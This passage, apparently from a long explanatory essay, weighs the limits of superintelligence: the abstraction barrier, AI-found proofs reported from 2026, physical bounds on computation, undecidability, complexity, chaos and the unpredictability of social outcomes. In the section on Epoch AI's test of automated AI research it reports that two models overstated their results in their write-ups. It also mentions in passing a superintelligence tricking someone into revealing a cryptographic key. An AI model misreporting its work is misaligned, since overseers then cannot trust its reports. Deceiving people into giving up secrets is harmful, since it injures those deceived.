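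Developers train models with more than imitation. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often reward a model for succeeding at artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the imitation stage, or more. A model that earns a reward when its proof passes a checker can learn methods that nobody has written down. But if people decide the rewards, progress could again stop near the human level, because their judgements can't improve the model any further once they can't tell which of two answers is better.

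### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at DeepMind, suspects a deeper limit. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that AI trained mainly on human work can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. People developed the concept of force by pushing, lifting and watching things, and then expressed it in words and equations. A language model starts with the words and equations. If he is right, such a model might seem superhuman only because it has more speed and memory.

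Lerchner's underlying argument is that computation is a description someone applies to a physical process, so the states of a computer stand for something only because a being with experiences has decided what they mean. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop, 2026) traces this idea to earlier thinkers, including Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who warned against confusing a map with the territory. The argument is mainly about whether computation could produce consciousness. Even if it couldn't, one would still have to show that a system without experiences can't form a useful new concept, and evolution, which has no experiences, produced wings and eyes.

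Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1600 could have done it either. General relativity took more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia*, many generations of scientists and much better instruments. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the model a long time to work, along with telescopes and laboratories.

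The paper doesn't present the barrier as final. Even if each system stopped near the human level, large groups of fast copies might go far beyond it. Systems that learned from sensors and their own experiments might overcome the barrier itself, though they would have to wait for the experiments to run. AlphaZero is some evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis because, by playing against itself, it formed chess concepts that even world champions could learn from. But people had given it the board, the pieces and the rules.

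### Two mathematical results and a failed invention

The discoveries of late 2026 are a harder test because they went beyond what human experts had achieved. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. "Linear time" means a network with twice as many links takes about twice as long to solve. Since 1995, computer scientists had known a linear-time method that relies on random choices, but they had never found a deterministic one, which makes no random choices.

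In a November blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson quoted the three researchers' account of how they did it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

Three days earlier, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

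Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the two of them working on a combination of two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me".

He gives one example out of tens. The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a related problem in a different number system. Stepanov's argument uses "multiplicity", a way of counting the same solution more than once. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

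Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it. Nobody has a version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively.

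Both results are strong evidence against the idea that a system trained on human work can't surpass human experts. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier. The Riemann proof extends a human method, and a mathematician chose the starting point, so a defender of the barrier could call it a recombination of human concepts. But most human breakthroughs also extend earlier methods. Unless defenders specify in advance what would count as a new concept, no mathematical result could prove them wrong.

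The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch challenged two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had never seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even with prior knowledge of the human method.

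The test used a single method, and Epoch chose one that had worked. Most human researchers would probably have failed to invent it too, so the result shows that the two models were behind the best work in a field, not that they had reached a ceiling. Still, their failure is striking given the mathematical results. One likely reason is that the feedback is less reliable. A proof-checker can establish whether each step is valid, while a new training method can look good in a small experiment and fail in a larger one. If that is the main difficulty, AI may stay below the best human researchers for longest in fields where telling good ideas from bad ones is slow and expensive.

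## What do physics and mathematics rule out?

The firmest limits anyone has proposed for AI are laws of physics and mathematical proofs, because nothing can overcome them. A better experiment or a new training method might overcome other obstacles, such as unreliable feedback.

### Landauer's limit and the brain's 20 watts

Computers lose information all the time, for example when they overwrite an old result with a new one. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that must turn into heat when this happens:

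energy to erase one bit ≥ *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is 2.97 × 10^−21 joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why there is a minimum in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another part of the computer, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

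The brain's 20 watts are 20 joules a second, so the limit allows this many erasures:

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^−21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 per second

Estimates of how much the brain computes are much lower, though very uncertain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. If each operation erased one bit, 20 watts could support 6.7 million times the middle estimate, or from about 67,000 to 670 million times across the range. An ordinary circuit might erase 1,000 bits in each multiplication, which would divide all these multiples by 1,000.

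Today's chips are much further from the limit than the brain seems to be. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. This takes extra time and memory, and correcting random errors would still produce heat, but no known law sets a minimum energy for the calculation itself.

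### The most a kilogram can compute

Energy limits speed as well. A physical system needs a minimum time to change from one state into a clearly different one, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. Every logical operation requires such a change, so Lloyd could work out the highest possible speed of a computer with energy *E*:

operations per second ≤ 2*E* ÷ (π*ħ*)

Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that reached this speed. Its memory would hold about 10^31 bits, according to *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015). Dividing the work among more processors wouldn't raise the total speed, because each processor would have less energy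 and run more slowly.

Lloyd's figure is exactly four times the limit that the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962. Bremermann's limit is *mc*²/*h*, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, where *h* is the Planck constant (2π*ħ*). Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time. The difference barely matters here, since both limits are far above anything that exists.

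The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on information. If a system has energy *E* and fits inside a sphere of radius *R*, then:

bits ≤ 2π*RE* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2)

A brain of 1.4 kilograms with a radius of 7 centimetres could hold at most 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Its actual memory is probably closer to 10^15 bits, if each of its hundreds of trillions of connections stores a few bits.

| | Rough estimate for the brain | Physical limit | Orders of magnitude left |
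|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on 20 watts | 10^15 operations a second | 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second (Landauer) | About 7, or 4 at 1,000 bits per operation |
| Computing with 1.4 kg | 10^15 operations a second | 7.6 × 10^50 operations a second (Lloyd) | About 36 |
| Memory in 1.4 kg | 10^15 bits | 2.5 × 10^42 bits (Bekenstein) | About 27 |

Nobody knows how to build a machine anywhere near the limits in the last two rows. In a real laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its atoms and does no computing. The ultimate laptop would have to compute with all of that energy, so it would resemble a small ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Only a black hole would reach Bekenstein's limit.

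The true limits may also be somewhat lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that no real clock is perfect, and that this cuts Lloyd's figure by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial computing. That would still leave about 27 in the second row. *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle* derives a trade-off between memory and speed:

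bits of memory × (operations per second)² ≤ about 10^86

For a laptop that does 10^10 operations a second on 10^10 bits, the square of the speed times the memory is only 10^30. At the limit on this product, a machine that ran ten times as fast could have only a hundredth of the memory.

### A large mind or a unified one

Because no signal can travel faster than light, the parts of a mind must be less closely connected if it grows beyond a certain size. Light travels 300 kilometres in the millisecond that a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. A mind that thinks at human speed and is as closely connected as a brain can therefore be no more than 300 kilometres across. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast, the limit falls to 300 metres, and if it thinks a million times as fast, to 30 centimetres.

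A bigger mind can still have more memory and do more total work, but its parts have to act more independently. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so if a mind that size thought at human speed, its two sides would communicate like two people exchanging letters. Lloyd notes that a computer that spreads its energy over a large volume suits parallel work, while a compact one suits sequential work.

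### Gödel and Turing

Some limits would remain even with unlimited energy and time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program existed, called Checker. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Checker predicts. If Checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever, and if Checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. Checker is wrong either way, so a Checker that is always right can't exist.

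Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from those axioms. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, often called G, which amounts to "G has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms are consistent, G has no proof, so G is true.

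The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes people superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. A theorem-proving machine follows a set of axioms and rules, so there is a G that it can't prove. But a person who understands Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. If the argument is right, machine intelligence has a limit that human intelligence doesn't have.

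But the person knows only that G is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that G is true, the person must also know that the axioms are consistent, and people are not reliable judges of this. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

People also have blind spots. Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but that doesn't show that they are more intelligent than Lucas.

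People have no special talent for Turing's problem either. A simple type of computer with five internal states has about 17 trillion possible programs. In 1989 researchers found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online group proved that any of these programs that runs longer than that never stops, and they needed computers to do it.

Both theorems therefore apply to people as well as machines. They rule out a single method that works in every case, but a superintelligence could still prove far more theorems than people can.

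### Wiedermann's argument

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used uncomputable problems in a different way. He argued that human intelligence may already be at a level that no growth in computing power could take a machine beyond. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A mind is not a fixed program. It interacts with the world and changes in ways that nobody could specify in advance, like a computer whose owner keeps replacing the parts.
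2. Formally, systems that change in this way can do more than any fixed program. They form an infinite hierarchy, with some levels above the human one.
3. Human intelligence has an upper bound at Σ₂, a class of problems that includes uncomputable ones.
4. The difficulty of some problems in Σ₂ grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.
5. Even exponential growth in computing power can't solve such problems, so it can't produce superintelligence.

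A typical Σ₂ question is whether a given program stops on only finitely many inputs. Nobody can settle this just by running the program, because there are always more inputs to try and some runs may never end.

The argument fails because an upper bound on human ability is no evidence that people reach it. Nobody is more than ten metres tall, but a five-metre ladder is still taller than any person. There is no good evidence that people can reliably answer uncomputable questions. If contact with an unpredictable world did give human minds some extra power, a robot or a program connected to the internet could get it the same way.

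Wiedermann's levels depend on which problems a system could solve in principle, not on how well it solves them, so Stockfish and a beginner's chess program can be at the same level. A superintelligence could likewise be at the same level as people and still outperform them in virtually every field, as Bostrom's definition requires.

### Legg's theorem about predictors

Shane Legg, who helped devise the Legg-Hutter score, proved a more informative result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). It concerns programs that read a sequence one bit at a time and guess each bit before seeing it. A program has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly.

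For every such program, there is a sequence it never learns, in which each bit is the opposite of the program's guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. It will be wrong about every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, although the pattern is easy to see.

To generate the defeating sequence, one needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) is therefore hardly greater than the predictor's. It follows that:

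if a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its own complexity is at least about *n*

No short, elegant program can be a powerful predictor of everything. AIXI escapes this result only because no computer can run it.

Legg also showed that powerful predictors exist but that, beyond some level, nobody can prove how powerful a particular one is. Suppose mathematicians could prove from some set of axioms that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a trillion. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The number one trillion takes only about 40 bits to write, so the program might be a few thousand bits long. But by the first result, no program much shorter than a trillion bits could print that predictor. This is a contradiction, so the proof can't exist. Stronger axioms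 would raise this limit but couldn't remove it.

The theorem implies that a powerful predictor must contain a great deal of information, but it doesn't cap how well a machine can predict. Designers can build that information in, or the machine can learn it from data. Language models do the latter: the learning algorithm is short, but the trained model may have a trillion connection strengths. Developers also find good models by training and testing them, so they don't need a proof. The theorem matters more when the goal is mathematical certainty that a new system predicts better across the board, including when an AI is redesigning itself.

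### P, NP and two new lower bounds

Many problems are computable but seem to take far too long to solve. In 3-SAT, for example, one has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, and a supercomputer that checked 10^18 of them a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Yet anyone can check a proposed solution in minutes.

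The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, including 3-SAT, are not in P. If they are right, no fast method solves every case of 3-SAT, so even a superintelligence could not find one.

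Nobody has proved this, but AI has proved related limits. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a conjecture about the "permanent", a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. They showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had considered this a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

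The next day OpenAI used AI to prove a limit on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables takes about *n*³ steps. Since the 1960s, mathematicians had been finding methods with lower powers, without knowing how low they could go. The lowest possible power is 9/4, or 2.25, and no AI can improve on it. For tables with a million rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 3 × 10^13 steps instead of 10^18. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected proving any such minimum above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

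### What happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI has also removed a supposed limit. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases with *n* variables. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

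The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the new running time. Leaving out a minor factor, it is:

2^(constant × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

As *n* grows, log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. But the ratio shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables, and the constant multiplying it is large.

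The new methods are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the better version of OpenAI's method simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the separate conditions). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

Majdoddin (2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*) estimates that Anthropic's method would start to beat the best older ones at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin also found that no method in a broad class that works the same way could beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

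Most of the results that relied on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing ETH with this hypothesis. It rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99, and the new methods aren't fast enough to refute it. One of the surviving results concerns finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. ETH ruled out methods much faster than 2^(*n*^0.5) steps, while the older hypothesis rules out methods that take 2^(*n*^0.49) steps.

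The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what could replace it if it fails. A limit that rests on such a conjecture is less secure than a proven one, although in this case the limit changed by too little to make a detectable difference on any computer.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most others

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some cases of 3-SAT are hard. Engineers routinely solve cases with millions of variables when they check chip designs, because real designs have regularities that a program can exploit. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although finding such routes in general is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

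Another example is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai found a method in 2015 that is much faster in the worst case than any before it. But *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) reports that Babai said his method couldn't compete with existing programs, which almost always solve the problem extremely well.

An approximate answer is often good enough too. If every clause in a 3-SAT problem has three different variables, setting each variable by tossing a coin satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, since only one of the eight combinations of values for its variables makes a clause fail. But if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee more than seven eighths on every problem whose clauses can all be satisfied.

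Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A supercomputer that examined 10^18 a second would take about a billion times the age of the universe to go through them all, so perfect play is out of reach unless someone finds a great shortcut. Physics doesn't rule it out, since Lloyd's ultimate laptop could go through every position in about a millionth of a second, but no one can build such a computer. Superhuman play takes so much less computation that a phone is enough. A chess engine ignores nearly all the positions and estimates the value of the rest, and it can beat the world champion just by making fewer and smaller mistakes.

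*Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where secret codes remain secure. Codes differ from most practical problems because their designers make every case hard, and an almost correct key is worthless. A superintelligence might therefore fail to break a well-designed code by calculation, though it could still trick someone into revealing the key.

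### From general limits to particular feats

Genewein and colleagues list the fundamental limits on superintelligence in a table. The table includes physics, logic and computational complexity, as well as the time experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter and the imprecision of measurements. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but that these limits rarely show whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

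They seem to be right about ageing. Bekenstein's bound limits the information in a human body to about 10^45 bits, but this doesn't help us judge whether a treatment could keep the body young.

Whether physics rules out simulating a brain depends on how much detail the simulation needs. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, 10^15 operations a second are enough, and a single chip can already do that many. A simulation of every atom would have to update about 10^26 atoms 10^15 times for each second of brain activity, or 10^41 updates in all. Even if each update erased only one bit, Landauer's limit would allow a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature at most 3.5 × 10^29 updates a second, so simulating one second would take at least 9,000 years.

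## What limits come from the world a mind acts in?

The world can limit what a mind achieves even if its intelligence has no limit. For example, no known law of physics forbids a treatment for ageing, but finding out whether one works could take decades, because researchers must wait to see whether the treated people live longer. A more intelligent scientist might have to wait just as long.

### Returns to intelligence

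Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking the same about intelligence. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps.

The returns to intelligence are how much more a mind achieves for a given gain in intelligence. They can start high and fall almost to zero. A shopkeeper who gets one bill in ten wrong would benefit from being better at arithmetic, but one who never gets a bill wrong would not. Amodei lists five things a mind needs besides intelligence, and a shortage of any of them can limit how much extra intelligence helps.

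| Factor | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests on cells that replace tests on animals |
| Data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose among them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Inherent complexity | The paths of three bodies that attract one another are chaotic | Very little |
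| Human constraints | Laws, rules for clinical trials, people's habits | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to limit a very intelligent AI at first. He thinks it would eventually get round many of them, but never the laws of physics. One reader in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to get round, because AI could put far more thought into each one than our whole civilisation has ever put into any topic. That is a fair reason not to assume that present delays are permanent, but it doesn't show how long AI would take to overcome them.

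The human constraints depend partly on the AI's goals. Amodei assumes that it respects the law and avoids harming people, and an AI that didn't would escape some of these limits. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* adds that some problems don't seem to persist for lack of ideas. People have had creative plans for American health care for decades but have lacked the political will to carry them out. A superintelligence with a better plan would face the same difficulty, unless it was also much better at persuading people.

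### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change everything that follows. Forecasters can never measure the starting state exactly, so their errors grow too. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a certain size. Better instruments then buy this much extra time:

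extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Instruments that are 1,000 times as accurate make the starting error 1,000 times smaller. The error grows back to its old size after about ten doublings, which take 20 days, so the forecast stays useful for 20 more days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Extending a ten-day forecast to one year would require instruments about 10^53 times as accurate. Amodei makes the same point about the three bodies in the table, whose motion even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can.

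In this example there is always more time to buy, at a terrible price. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in 1969 that the real atmosphere may be worse. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so an error in a small swirl spreads quickly to the next size up. Suppose it takes 5 days for errors to spread from swirls 500 kilometres across to weather systems of 1,000 kilometres, 2.5 days to spread from 250 to 500 kilometres, and half as long again for each smaller size:

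5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 10 days

Someone who measures every swirl in the atmosphere down to 250 kilometres across can forecast the weather 7.5 days ahead. Measuring down to one kilometre extends the forecast to 9.99 days, and no instrument could extend it beyond 10. Lorenz estimated the limit at about an hour for single clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. His result depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among swirls of different sizes, so it is a finding about a model, not a proven law.

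Many meteorologists now think day-to-day weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the resulting forecasts had some skill beyond 30 days. This method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires knowing the later weather. Other researchers have found that AI weather models don't reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, so such a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

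AI has considerably improved weather forecasts within the limit. AFP reported in November 2026 that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It also predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season.

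These gains are consistent with chaos. If errors double every two days, a forecaster can gain a day by making them only about 30% smaller. An extra day is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, and forecasters had been gaining only about one per decade. The AI starts from much the same observations as the older models, so forecasters could have been getting more out of those observations. But the hurricane forecasts reach only about five days ahead, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could forecast a storm's path a month ahead.

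A limit on prediction doesn't always limit action. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Miami on a given day next September, but we know that September is in hurricane season, and builders can make houses that withstand hurricanes without knowing when one will come.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, "That Alien Message", that people greatly underestimate how much a mind can learn from little data. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to blink in patterns, which turn out to be pictures from another universe that arrive years apart. With so much time and intelligence, people work out a great deal about the senders from very few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis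 by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

The amount of data is not the limiting factor. Each yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 1,000 observations could in theory pick one out of 2^1000. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits. Scientists could clearly learn more from their data than they do.

The bits also have to bear on the question. The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected in a 2023 essay that general relativity can't be deduced from a falling apple. Over a fall of one metre, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Both theories predict the same three frames, so by Bayes' rule the frames don't change the odds between them, no matter who is watching. A much simpler rule, that things speed up steadily as they fall,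 fits the frames just as well.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of the theory, which is more defensible. Thinking of it early could save a lot of time, because a mind with the right hypothesis knows what to measure. By 1915, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein used this drift to support his new theory, and a better mind might have explained it in 1860. But astronomers still had to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, as they did in 1919, to find out whether gravity bends starlight by the amount Einstein predicted.

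The economists Dominitz and Manski study the same difficulty in social science, where more data of the same kind often doesn't help. They note that American election polls now commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. If some people don't answer, the true share of supporters lies between these limits:

lowest = (share of supporters among those who answered) × (share who answered)

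highest = lowest + (share who didn't answer)

Suppose 2% of the people contacted for a poll answer, and 55% of those who answer support a candidate. Without any assumption about the others, the candidate's support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 1.1% to 99.1%. Contacting a thousand times as many people doesn't narrow this range if the same share refuse. Only a different kind of data or an assumption can do that. Pollsters usually assume that people who refuse are like those who answer, after adjusting for factors such as age and education.

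Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's kind of AI will do better than people at this. They are right that nobody can get the answer from the sample alone, but real polls come much closer than the range from 1.1% to 99.1% suggests, because the usual assumptions are roughly true. A superintelligence could choose better assumptions, or look for voting records and other data that pollsters haven't thought of using.

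### Why some knowledge has to wait

Often the missing data doesn't exist until somebody does an experiment. Amodei writes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or even decades. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, because each result determines what to try next. If a cure needs four two-year studies in a row, it will take at least eight years unless somebody finds a way to skip or shorten a study. Such delays also matter for how fast AI could improve itself, since Ord expects any explosive progress to end once developers can't shorten the improvement cycle further.

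Amodei still thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. One reason is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

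The argument is stronger for inventing tools than for testing cures. AlphaFold can now predict in minutes a protein shape that once took a laboratory months to measure, which lets biologists skip many slow experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 shapes that people had measured over half a century. No such collection exists for the long-term effects of a new drug on the human body, and a good enough simulation of the body would itself require many measurements.

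### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Some of the best evidence on inherent unpredictability comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and collected nearly 13,000 facts about each by the time the child was nine. The challenge was to predict six things about the family when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction, and whether the household was struggling to pay for basics.

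The organisers gave 160 teams the full data for half of the families and kept back the age-15 results for the rest. Teams could use any method, and many used machine learning. The organisers scored them by R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

The best team reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. The best entries were also barely better than the organisers' comparison formula, a simple one that used four facts about the family.

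The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to what happened. That suggests the methods had found most of the useful information in the data, and that a superintelligence with the same data would have found little more. It doesn't show that the children's lives were inherently unpredictable, because the data left out much that mattered, such as what a child's friends were like, and covered only a few thousand families.

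Lundberg and another group of researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. In a 2024 paper, they distinguished between error caused by having too few examples and error that would remain with any number of examples. Some of the second kind came from events after the last survey, so the data from age nine could not include them. They expect many life outcomes to stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

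Larger datasets have helped predict at least one outcome, whether someone will die within four years. Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a program called life2vec on Denmark's national records of millions of people's jobs, incomes, addresses and health. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within the following four years, and its predictions were correct about 78% of the time.

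That would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because very few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 2% do, and the program is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who live. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 156 of the 200 who die, but it would also flag 2,156 who live. Only about one in 15 of the people it flagged would die.

### Games where perfect play only draws

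Researchers can sometimes measure exactly how well a game can be played, which isn't possible in most of life. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Their computers had been working on it, with breaks, since 1989. They found that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Marion Tinsley, the greatest human checkers player, lost only seven games in 45 years, two of them to Schaeffer's program Chinook. Tinsley and Chinook drew 33 of the 39 games in their 1992 match. Even an infinitely intelligent opponent could not have beaten Tinsley unless he made a losing mistake, so it could have done only slightly better against him than Chinook did.

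A rating based on results, such as Elo in chess, therefore stops rising near the ceiling. If a perfect player draws 95% of its games against a very strong opponent and wins the other 5%, it scores 52.5% of the points. That puts it only about 17 Elo points ahead, even if it understands the game far better.

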